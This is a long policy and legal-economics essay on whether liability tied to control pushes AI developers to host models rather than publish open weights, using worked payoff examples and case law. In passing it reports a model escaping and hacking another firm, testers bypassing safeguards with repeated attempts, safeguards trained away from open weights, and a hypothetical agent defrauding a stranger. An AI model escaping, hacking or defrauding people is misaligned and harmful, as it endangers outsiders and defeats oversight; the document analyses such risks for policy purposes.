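# Whether control-based liability pushes developers away from releasing open model weights

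## Open weights, hosted access and the ways a developer can be liable

Control-based liability is a family of legal rules under which whoever controls, or could have controlled, the source of a harm has to pay for it. Lawyers and policy writers have proposed such rules for artificial intelligence, so that the party in control of a model would compensate anyone the model harms. Attaching liability to control, or to giving it up, could influence whether a developer keeps a model on its own servers or publishes it for anyone to download, because publication ends most of the developer's control. That choice matters to safety researchers, outside auditors and smaller companies, who can do things with a downloaded model that they cannot do with one on somebody else's servers.

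### From internal use to open weights

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers inside the function. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good, and the final weights hold nearly everything that makes the model useful. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). But the finished weights are only data, so they are easy to carry. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a press account of OpenAI staff arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

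When developers decide how to release a model, they choose who gets a copy of that data and who has to send in questions instead. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and the table follows theirs, with an added row for restricted sharing. In the table, an API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

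| Option | What outsiders can do | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly | The developer | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access, through an application | Type requests into a website or app | The developer | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted access, through an API | Send requests from their own software and build products on the answers | The developer | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
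| Hosted access, with fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the developer's servers | The developer | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Restricted sharing | More or less, depending on who they are | The developer and sometimes a few chosen recipients | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Open weights with data and code | All of that, and study how the developer trained the model | Anyone | BigScience's BLOOM |

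Internal use can still injure people outside the company. Developers run their most capable models in-house, mainly to speed up their own research, and Ramakrishnan notes that one such model has already escaped and hacked into another firm. Restricted sharing, which policy writers often call structured access, takes many forms. Anthropic released one powerful model to custodians of critical infrastructure and a few others before releasing it more widely, and OpenAI has users verify their identity before certain high-risk cybersecurity work. In these cases the developer decides who gets what access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators decide instead.

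An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the training data and code are public. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition. It does so because many of the risks that people attribute to open models arise because the developer gives up exclusive control over use when it releases the weights, which bears directly on liability.

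How a developer releases a model also determines how much outsiders can see. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs, while white-box access lets someone inspect and alter the weights and the internal activity that produces those outputs. Open weights give everyone white-box access. Hosted access is normally black-box, but a host can grant white-box access to only a single auditor. White-box access does not include the training data, which is just as necessary for some research.

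### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model, and a small firm builds a health-advice chatbot on it. The firm is a downstream developer, meaning one that modifies another developer's model or builds a product on it. A user asks the chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can safely take. It gives a dose several times too high, and she takes it and ends up in hospital.

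In the hosted version of the story, the chatbot sends each question to the developer's servers through the API and relays the answer. In the downloaded version, the firm has copied the weights onto its own machines and perhaps fine-tuned them.

A developer that hosts its model has a good deal of power both before and after an accident. It can log requests and scan them for warning signs, require proof of age or profession before unlocking some abilities, and cut off a single user or a whole firm. If complaints about dosages come in, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every product that relies on the model gets the correction at once. It keeps this power over customised versions, because a firm that fine-tunes through the API never takes the result off the developer's servers. Ramakrishnan considers these protections substantial but "decidedly imperfect", and he quotes testers at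 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), who found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

If the firm downloads the model instead, the developer loses nearly all of this. It does not see the question or the answer. It can post a corrected model and a warning, but the firm may never install the new model or read the warning. The developer also cannot take the model back. Bengio and colleagues point out that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find models, can remove a listing, and that this stops many casual users. Copies on private machines survive, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta tried to limit who could have its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite this as a sign that such limits are hard to enforce. AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models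 on Cyber?* (2026), describes the options a host has as "lost permanently" once a model is released.

Safeguards built into a model remain when its weights are released, but anyone who holds the weights can train them away. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. When AISI tested the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. AISI estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

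Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, holds that a developer loses all operational control over a model once it publishes the weights. This slightly overstates the loss. Many people run open models through commercial platforms such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that these platforms know which models they are running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. The developer has no such option when a firm runs the model on its own hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that those who fine-tune, host and redeploy a model need their own safety procedures, because the developer's do not cover them.

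A developer that plans to release its weights therefore has to do its safety work early. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that malicious users have less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

### Negligence, strict liability, products liability and vicarious liability

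Who might owe the hospitalised user money, and what would she have to prove? Four bodies of law give different answers.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. She would have to show, for instance, that a careful developer would have tested the model on questions about medicines and that this one did not. She does not need a contract with the developer. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and an AI developer's duty covers developing, storing and releasing its systems. The firm owes her the same duty for its own work, such as the fine-tuning.

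Under strict liability, care is no defence. IRMI's insurance glossary entry, *strict liability*, gives the standard case of a manufacturer that pays for the injuries a dangerous product causes, however carefully it made the product. The user would still have to prove that the model's answer caused her injury, but the developer would owe her the same amount even if it had run every test known to the field.

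Products liability falls on commercial suppliers of defective products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the leading American summary of the doctrine, applies it to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". It reaches the whole chain of supply, so a user could sue the firm that sold her a chatbot as well as the developer behind it. It is often called strict liability, but some of its tests come close to negligence. Whether software counts as a product remains unsettled in much of the United States. The commercial condition matters even more for open weights, because a developer that publishes a model for free, with no business motive, probably falls outside the doctrine. Ramakrishnan warns against simply dropping the condition. If free publication counted, a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put a free app online would be liable along with the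 company that trained it.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone, or something, acting on one's behalf. Wicke (2012) reports in *Vicarious Liability* that nearly all modern European legal systems impose it on employers for their employees' wrongs at work. The usual justification is that an employer who gains from other people's labour should also bear the added risk. Some scholars would extend the idea to AI systems. A court would then ask whether a human adviser who gave the user that dosage would have been at fault, and if so, hold whoever the chatbot was working for liable. This fits the hosted version of the story far better than the downloaded one, because a model on a stranger's computer is hard to describe as working for the company that trained it.

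Each of the four sets out what the victim has to prove, and control helps determine whom she can prove it against, so none of them is a control rule in itself. A legislature could make the current operator of a model strictly liable, make the original developer liable only for carelessness in releasing it, or do both.

### What "control" can mean

In the most literal sense, the person or company whose machines are running the model when the harm happens has control of it. Control can also mean the power to change the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define it along these lines, as the ability to influence a system "in a desired way", including by adjusting or halting it. A third meaning is the choice to release the weights, which the developer makes once and cannot undo. In the broadest sense, anyone who could have prevented the harm, at any stage, had control.

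In the hosted version of the painkiller story, the developer has control in every one of these senses, though the firm could also have prevented the harm. In the downloaded version, each has control in only some of them. The firm possesses the model, and only it can change the copy that gave the bad answer, but the developer chose to release the model. Both could have prevented the injury, the developer by testing for dosage errors and the firm by blocking dosage questions or sending them to a pharmacist. A statute that places liability on "the party in control" of the model without defining control does not determine which of them pays.

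*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) adopts the broadest meaning of control. Buytaert bases his view of AI on his experience as the founder of Drupal, a free program for running websites. The Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent site that somebody runs on its code, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security holes, because it controls that. For AI, he would hold developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, product builders for what they let the model do, and users for deliberate misuse. A developer would therefore remain responsible for the decision to release a model's weights after they are out.

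Possible liability rules fall between two extremes. Under a current-control rule, whoever controls the model when the harm occurs is liable, so a developer's liability ends when its control does. Under a release-responsibility rule, a developer that chose to give up control remains responsible for the consequences of that choice. Buytaert's comparison with alcohol illustrates the second rule. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody, even though the bar has no control over them once they leave.

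Existing proposals come close to both ends of this range. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) contains a proposal to make a developer that stays closed liable for every reported harm unless it can show that its model was not the cause. This is close to a current-control rule, although it targets secrecy about model development as much as possession of the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a scheme that would make commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harms from defective or missing safeguards, which is close to a release-responsibility rule for commercial publishers.

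These two kinds of rule may push developers in opposite directions, since publishing the weights lets a developer avoid liability under a current-control rule but exposes it to liability under a release-responsibility rule. The simplest baseline for testing this is a hypothetical world in which the developer pays nothing for harm however it releases the model. Negligence law already applies to AI developers, but imagining such a world separates the effect of a rule from the revenue, rivalry and reputation that also shape a release decision. The comparison must also include the developer's main alternative, hosting the model, because a rule that adds the same cost to both options may shrink the developer's business without moving it from one to the other. The question for any particular rule is whether, compared with no liability, it makes publishing the weights less attractive relative to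 hosting.

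## Economic reasoning about which way liability pushes a release decision

People who expect control-based liability to keep models behind APIs usually have a chain of reasoning like this in mind:

- A model does more harm once its developer publishes the weights, because the developer can no longer watch for misuse or correct mistakes.
- The law makes the developer pay for that harm.
- Victims can prove which model injured them.
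- The developer has enough money for the threat of paying to matter.
- Publishing does not bring in enough extra income to cover the damages.

Together, these premises imply that the developer will host the model instead of releasing its weights, so anyone who disputes that conclusion has to dispute a premise. Whether the developer pays for harm after release depends on the liability rule. It pays under a release-responsibility rule but not under a current-control rule. The other premises are factual, and any of them could be false whichever rule a legislature picks.

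### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either host it or publish the weights. In this example, which uses invented figures, hosting would earn the developer 60 and cause 30 of expected harm to other people. Open release would earn 40, perhaps from consulting and related services, and cause 50 of expected harm. For simplicity, assume the developer is strictly liable wherever a rule applies to it, so it pays for the harm however careful it was.

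| Rule | What hosting leaves the developer | What open release leaves the developer | Better for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 60 | 40 | Hosting, by 20 |
| Current-control rule | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 | Release, by 10 |
| Release-responsibility rule, victims prove all harm | 60 − 30 = 30 | 40 − 50 = −10 | Hosting, by 40 |
| Release-responsibility rule, victims prove 80% of hosted harm and 20% of open harm | 60 − 24 = 36 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Hosting, by 6 |

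With no liability, the developer ignores the harm and hosts the model. Under a current-control rule, it pays 30 if it hosts and nothing if it publishes the weights, because someone else is running the copies when they cause harm. It therefore publishes, which raises the total harm from 30 to 50. Under a release-responsibility rule, publishing would cost the developer more than it earns, so it would rather shelve the model than publish it.

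Let H be the harm from hosting a model and R the harm from releasing it openly, and let h and r be the shares of each harm that the developer pays for. Liability reduces the value of hosting by hH and the value of release by rR, so compared with no liability, it pushes the developer towards release whenever hH is greater than rR. A current-control rule sets r to zero, so it favours release however dangerous the open model is. A release-responsibility rule raises r, but rR may still be smaller than hH.

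The condition also shows what happens if open models are less dangerous than is usually assumed. Ramakrishnan thinks open release does carry extra risk, but he cites a statement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that most of the security community thinks openly publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. He considers it an open empirical question whether this holds for AI models. If open release in the example caused only 20 of harm, a release-responsibility rule with perfect proof would leave the developer 30 from hosting and 20 from release. Hosting would still be the better choice for the developer, but its lead would shrink from 20 to 10, so full responsibility would push the developer towards publishing.

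A model of this kind cannot show the size of any effect. If hosting earned 600 instead of 60, a current-control rule would still push the developer towards release by 30, but the developer would host under every rule in the table. How often liability changes a decision depends on actual revenues, harms and the odds of a successful lawsuit. Measured effects in other industries, such as vaccines and small aircraft, are a better guide to that than algebra.

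### Proof and server logs

The table's last row comes from Ramakrishnan's point about evidence. He imagines a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of its newest model, knowing that publication makes misuse more likely. If a criminal then uses the open model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it hard to show that the attacker used that model and not another. If the developer had offered the model through an API, its logs could have shown what the attacker asked for and when. Because a plaintiff has to prove causation, the developer has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier option.

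In the example, victims can prove 80% of the harm from hosting and 20% of the harm from open release. The developer still hosts, but hosting's advantage over open release falls from 20 to 6. A rule that nominally makes the developer liable for all harm has therefore made open release more attractive, relative to hosting, than it was with no liability. With the hosting figure still at 80%, victims would have to prove 48% of the harm from open release before the rule stopped favouring open release. If they could prove less than 8%, the developer would release the weights.

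In practice, the size of the gap depends on the kind of harm. In the painkiller case, the patient knows which chatbot she used and the firm knows which model it downloaded, so she could trace the harm about as easily as if the developer had hosted the model. Harm from anonymous crime is much harder to trace. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. A company's server logs would not help her then, because she would not know they exist.

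Developers would not be liable for some of the harm caused by publishing weights, even with perfect records. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold an open-weight developer liable for harm done with a somewhat modified copy. He also thinks Meta's release of Llama 3.1 plausibly helped rival labs catch up. But if the leading labs responded by rushing out careless products, someone hurt by another lab's rushed product could not sue Meta, even though Meta's release had made the injury more likely.

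According to Ramakrishnan, the proof problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence, because under negligence the choice of release can itself be found careless. If a court would find that hosting this model was careful and publishing it was careless, the host owes nothing and keeps 60. The publisher owes whatever the victims can prove, still only 20% of 50, or 10, and keeps 30. Hosting now leads by 30, more than it did without liability, even though victims can prove no more than before.

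Courts also tend to require less proof of causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In the litigation over DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy, courts let victims who could not identify the manufacturer recover from drug companies in proportion to each company's market share. Courts could do something similar for open models, though market shares are hard to measure when anyone can copy the product for free.

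Liability can also give a developer a reason to avoid learning about its model's dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that tests its products and records the dangers creates evidence for plaintiffs, including evidence that could support punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). A host accumulates such evidence every day because it sees how people use the model and where it goes wrong, while a publisher mostly doesn't. Strict liability would not remove the reason to avoid this knowledge, because juries tend to award more against a company that knew about a danger.

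### Avoiding control, and leaving the bill with people who cannot pay

Hosting also gives a developer more ways to be at fault. A host can be careless in monitoring users, answering complaints or updating the model, while a developer that publishes the weights mainly risks liability for what it did before release.

Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod analysed the general form of this problem in *Beyond Master-Servant* (2005), a critique of vicarious liability. The traditional rule makes an organisation liable for its employees, whose work it controls, but usually not for its independent contractors. Close supervision can prevent accidents, but it also makes an organisation more likely to be liable for what the supervised person does. An organisation may therefore prefer to supervise less, even where closer supervision would cost less than the accidents it prevented. Arlen and MacLeod propose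 extending liability to some work that organisations hand to contractors, so that organisations gain less by avoiding supervision.

A model on its developer's servers is a little like an employee, and a downloaded copy is a little like a contractor, except that the developer has usually never met the person running it. Vicarious liability generally depends on control, which gives companies a reason to use contractors instead of employees. A rule that held AI developers liable only while they control a model would give them the same reason to release its weights. Release is more final, though, because a developer cannot recall its weights the way a company can bring contracted work back in-house.

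Making whoever runs a model pay for the harm works well if that person has money. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), one of the papers on which Ramakrishnan relies, explains what happens when the party at fault is judgment-proof, meaning too poor, too hard to find or too far away for a court to collect from. Someone with assets of 10 who might cause damage of 100 can lose only 10, a tenth of the harm. Such people therefore take too little care, engage in the dangerous activity too often, and have little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of it would cover losses they would never bear.

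Many of those who run open models fit this description, including small firms, anonymous fine-tuners and criminals in other countries. If those running copies of the model in the example could pay for only 10 of the 50 in harm, a current-control rule would leave the victims to bear the other 40. The developer would owe nothing, even though it might have been able to pay.

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) is the closest economic analysis of the developer's position. Hay and Spier find that when consumers can pay for the harm they do, holding them liable is more efficient than holding the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer still has a reason to build a safe product, because buyers who expect to pay for accidents will pay more for a product that causes fewer of them. This is the best economic case for a current-control rule, but it is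 weaker for open weights because most developers publish them for free. With no price to fall, a model's danger affects the developer only if businesses stop adopting the model or buying the services around it.

In a draft of the same paper, Hay and Spier (2003) write that when consumers are insolvent and only they are liable, consumers take too few precautions, manufacturers add too few safety features, and there is too much of the activity. For open models, that would mean careless deployment, too little work on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and too many releases.

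Hay and Spier's remedy, when consumers are otherwise alike, is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the consumer pays first and the manufacturer covers the shortfall. This would be a moderate form of the release-responsibility rule. Suppose those running the open model can pay 20 of the 50 in harm. The developer covers the other 30, which is also what it would pay as a host, so liability has no effect on its choice. The poorer the downstream users are, the more the rule favours hosting. Hay and Spier also find that residual liability distorts how much of a product people buy if those who want it most are either more or less likely than others to do harm with it. It also distorts the product's safety if buyers differ in wealth. In those cases, exempting the manufacturer may be more efficient. Users of open models vary enormously in wealth and intentions, so neither problem would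 be rare.

Developers can be judgment-proof too, so a release-responsibility rule would deter a rich company far more than a group of volunteers with no assets, and it might mainly change who publishes. Weil also concedes that developers might move to countries with gentler rules, and that a court may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets where the injury happened.

### Benefits the developer cannot collect

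The example so far leaves out the benefits of open release to people who never pay the developer. Outside researchers can study the model's internals, other companies can build on it without asking permission, and people can run it privately on their own machines. Suppose these benefits are worth 45 and hosting has no equivalent. If earnings roughly measure what paying customers gain, open release is worth 40 + 45 − 50 = 35 to society, while hosting is worth 60 − 30 = 30.

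Release would now leave society better off, but the developer's own payoffs have not changed. Under a release-responsibility rule, it still compares 30 from hosting with −10 from release, so it hosts. It would also host without any liability, by a margin of 20, because it cannot collect the 45 in public benefits in either case. The rule doubles that margin to 40. A current-control rule leads to the right outcome here, but only by luck, since it would lead to release even if the public benefits were zero and hosting were better for society by 40.

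Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes, but cannot charge for all the good it does, will hold back too much. He thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He argues that if the developer had to pay in cases like the second, it might stop sharing models with universities even when sharing was plainly a good idea.

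An older view is that a business that cannot cover the damage it causes should close. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge wrote that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if its profits would not pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that markets often fail to pay for useful things, and that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

Economists who favour strict liability would instead keep the liability and subsidise the benefit. Shavell takes this view, and Weil has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for kinds of AI development that benefit the public. In the example, a payment of 45 for publishing would leave the developer 35 from release and 30 from hosting, so it would publish. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature could run such a scheme, because the benefits of AI are too varied to price. He adds that even a lavishly subsidised developer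 would train its model to refuse useful requests that might lead to a lawsuit. This objection is strong when a developer is choosing how a model should answer millions of separate questions, but weaker for the decision to release, which a developer makes once per model and a government could reward with a single payment. Someone would still have to estimate the 45, and the developer would have reason to exaggerate it.

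### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

Weil's case for strict liability starts from the narrow range of questions courts usually ask in a negligence suit. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) predicts that courts will treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all. If he is right, courts might not review the decision to publish a model's weights either. Under negligence, a developer could then run the usual tests, publish a model whose safeguards it expected others to remove, and owe nothing.

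Under strict liability, the developer would have to weigh the whole release decision, using what it knows about its own model. Weil sees this as a particular advantage while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators would not have to settle that disagreement beforehand, because what the developer owes would depend on the injuries that actually happened. He also stresses harm to strangers, which many of the worst fears about open weights concern. A chatbot's dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, but the victim of a cyberattack was never a customer and has no such leverage.

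Ramakrishnan denies that negligence is so narrow. He argues that a court can treat releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger as careless in itself, and he quotes a Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is "too harmful to be used by anyone". In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence does not cover dangerous behaviour that nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer using this as its defence would be inviting punitive damages. In the lawsuits he examined over models' dangerous behaviour, developers had not tried this defence and argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

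He seems right that a court can ask whether a release should have happened, but it is less clear how often one will. The standard in the drug case is very demanding, and few open models would meet it, since most are useful to nearly everyone who downloads them. More often a court would have to decide whether a model with many good uses was too dangerous to publish. In the example with public benefits, it would need to know that release was worth 35 and hosting 30, which is a fine distinction for a jury. If it got this right, neither the careful publisher nor the careful host would owe anything, and hosting would regain its original lead of 20. A negligence rule would remove the penalty for a good release but give the developer no new reason to make one.

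Strict liability has its own weakness, because it relies on developers to judge the danger correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the winner's curse in auctions, where the most optimistic bidder wins and overpays. The companies that release most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. In the example, under a release-responsibility rule, a developer that correctly estimates the harm from open release at 50 will host the model. One that wrongly estimates it at 5 expects 35 from release, so it publishes the weights and pays for the harm afterwards if it can.

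Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that ordinary damages work badly for the largest disasters because no developer could pay them. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets can release its model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice improves its chances of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

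His second illustration gives costs as well, and the numbers support him only in part. The developer has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can buy one of three levels of safety:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to society | Cost plus expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
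| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability a developer that can lose only $5 billion stops at the basic one. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. So negligence improves its behaviour. Ramakrishnan says it also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive regime, but the figures don't support this. Spending $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million makes no financial sense, even if it removes every chance of being sued.

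Weil's solution is to award punitive damages after near misses. If a model does moderate harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for both the harm it did and the catastrophe it risked. This only works if near misses are common. Weil calculates that courts could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest harm a company can insure against if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but that the method would fail for the most extreme risks if there were only ten. Open weights complicate this approach because a near miss must be traceable to a model before anyone can sue over it, and a developer that learns from one cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

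### Compulsory insurance for released weights

Another way to deal with developers that cannot pay damages is to require them to buy insurance before they release a model's weights. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) set out such a scheme in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They worried that otherwise only the anonymous person who removed a model's safeguards would be held liable. Their precedent was nuclear power, where a plant's owner is liable for an accident regardless of fault.

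The proposal has legislators set a threshold for catastrophe in deaths or economic damage, possibly as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe above that threshold to which the model contributed, whoever caused it. The same would apply if an employee leaked the weights or an outsider stole them. The developer would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would set premiums according to what the model could do, so a model with no feasible path to a catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure, and developers would pay for good outside evaluations to lower their premiums.

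This scheme would push developers of dangerous models towards hosting more firmly than ordinary liability does. The developer pays the premium at release, while it is still making the decision, and does not have to guess about a lawsuit years later. The duty also applies only to weights that get out. In the worked example, with no other liability, any premium would widen hosting's lead beyond 20, and a host would pay nothing as long as it kept its weights secure. For most models, the premium and its effect would be close to zero.

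Insurance does not solve the problem of proof. An insurer pays only when its client is liable, so if victims can trace a fifth of the harm to the developer, a competitive premium will reflect roughly that fifth. Investigators might work much harder after a mass-casualty attack than after an ordinary fraud, which would make tracing more likely for the disasters this scheme is meant to cover.

Insurers might not sell the policies. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually insist on a cap and might find it impossible to insure risks so uncertain and potentially so large. They also mention critics who think that people overstate how well insurers monitor their clients. Gopal and colleagues would allow a liability cap like the one US law sets for nuclear accidents. Weil objects to such a cap for AI. He thinks it makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it gives a developer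 no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap.

If insurers refused to cover a model at any price, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on publishing it. That might be the right outcome for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be a poor one if insurers refused only because they lacked the data to price the risk.

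## How courts treat a developer that no longer controls its model

In American courts, the effect of publishing a model's weights on a developer's legal position depends on the kind of claim an injured person brings, and it applies only to copies that other people run. A company that also sells access to the model through an API still faces potential liability as a host for everything its own servers produce.

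### Vicarious liability

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uploads a model to a public repository without taking any care to train it against harmful answers. Someone downloads the model and asks it a question, and it falsely answers that an innocent man is a convicted arsonist. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that the man should have a claim against the developer, but not through vicarious liability, because a copy running on a stranger's computer is not acting on the developer's behalf. He compares the developer to a charity that gives a wayward young man job training. If the young man later commits a wrong while working for somebody else, he is not acting as the charity's agent. The same reasoning defeats a vicarious claim where a downloaded model advises a criminal on making a biological weapon.

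Vicarious liability would depend on whether a developer currently controls its model, which would give developers a reason to release the weights. That reason is weak for now because extending vicarious liability to AI models is still only a proposal.

If courts adopted vicarious liability for AI agents, developers would have a stronger reason to release a model's weights instead of hosting it, because vicarious liability would cover some losses that negligence does not. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit and could not recover it from the accountants for negligence. Courts still generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship, and they similarly limit claims for emotional distress. Suppose an AI agent defrauds a stranger of her savings while trying to keep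 its user's online business profitable. She may have no negligence claim, even if the developer was careless. Vicarious liability could give her a claim against a company that hosted the agent, but not against one that had published the model's weights.

Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by expanding negligence law instead. Courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The duty would cover downloaded copies as well as hosted ones, so a developer could not escape it by publishing the weights.

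### Products liability and the reason for publishing

Products liability applies only to commercial suppliers, so a developer's exposure to liability after publishing a model depends partly on why it published. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer publishes a model without adequately testing whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads a copy and talks to it, and it induces him to hurt himself. If the developer published the model for commercial advantage, a court could treat the release as a commercial distribution, because the *Restatement* counts people who give products away to promote "some other commercial activity". Technology companies sometimes give away one product to sell more of another, a strategy known as commoditising the complement. Ramakrishnan calls it arguable, though not entirely clear, that products liability covers a model released for this reason.

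The commercial-supplier requirement probably does little to change a company's choice between hosting a model and publishing it. A company that sells access would be a commercial supplier, and one that publishes strategically may be too, so publishing makes its liability less certain without clearly removing it. A university or volunteer group that publishes a model for research would probably stay outside the doctrine. Many releases have mixed motives, and a jury would have to decide whether a company that talks about open science was really seeking market share.

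Courts could cover non-commercial releases by dropping the requirement of a commercial motive, but the rule would then also cover the hobbyist in Ramakrishnan's example, who offers a free app. In that example, the model gives the locations of tall buildings to users who have shown clear signs of suicidal intent. Ramakrishnan finds it far less plausible to hold the hobbyist liable than the original developer.

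A court could exempt the hobbyist by looking to the reasons for products liability. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court listed three: the defendant can help make the product safe or press the manufacturer to do so, it may be the only supplier the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost of compensation. A hobbyist can do little about safety and has no customers to share the cost. But he may well be the only supplier the victim can reach if the developer is a foreign company or an anonymous group. Ramakrishnan worries that a series of such exceptions would make the law hard to predict.

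Even a commercial publisher has defences that suit open weights. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than its consumers would expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a third party had turned fertiliser into a weapon. The court applied this test and dismissed a claim against the manufacturer because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People who download model weights usually expect to be able to retrain them, so a court that reasoned the same way might find no defect in a model whose safeguards a criminal had trained away.

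The standard jury instructions are also hard to apply to model weights, because they ask about a product's design. A company writes the standing instructions that tell its chatbot how to behave, and a jury can compare them with safer ones. But training sets a model's weights by trial and error, so when a developer fails to notice a dangerous tendency in them, the complaint is about its testing. Ramakrishnan thinks asking jurors to compare the weights with "an alternative design" in such a case would confuse them.

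### Negligence in the decision to release

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). A plaintiff would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights could still be liable for carelessness in any of these except monitoring.

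Publishing weights is itself a risky act that a jury can judge, and the developer owes a duty of care when it publishes them, even though it no longer controls the copies afterward. In the teenager's case, a negligence claim is therefore available whatever the developer's motive, unless a judge makes an exception on policy grounds.

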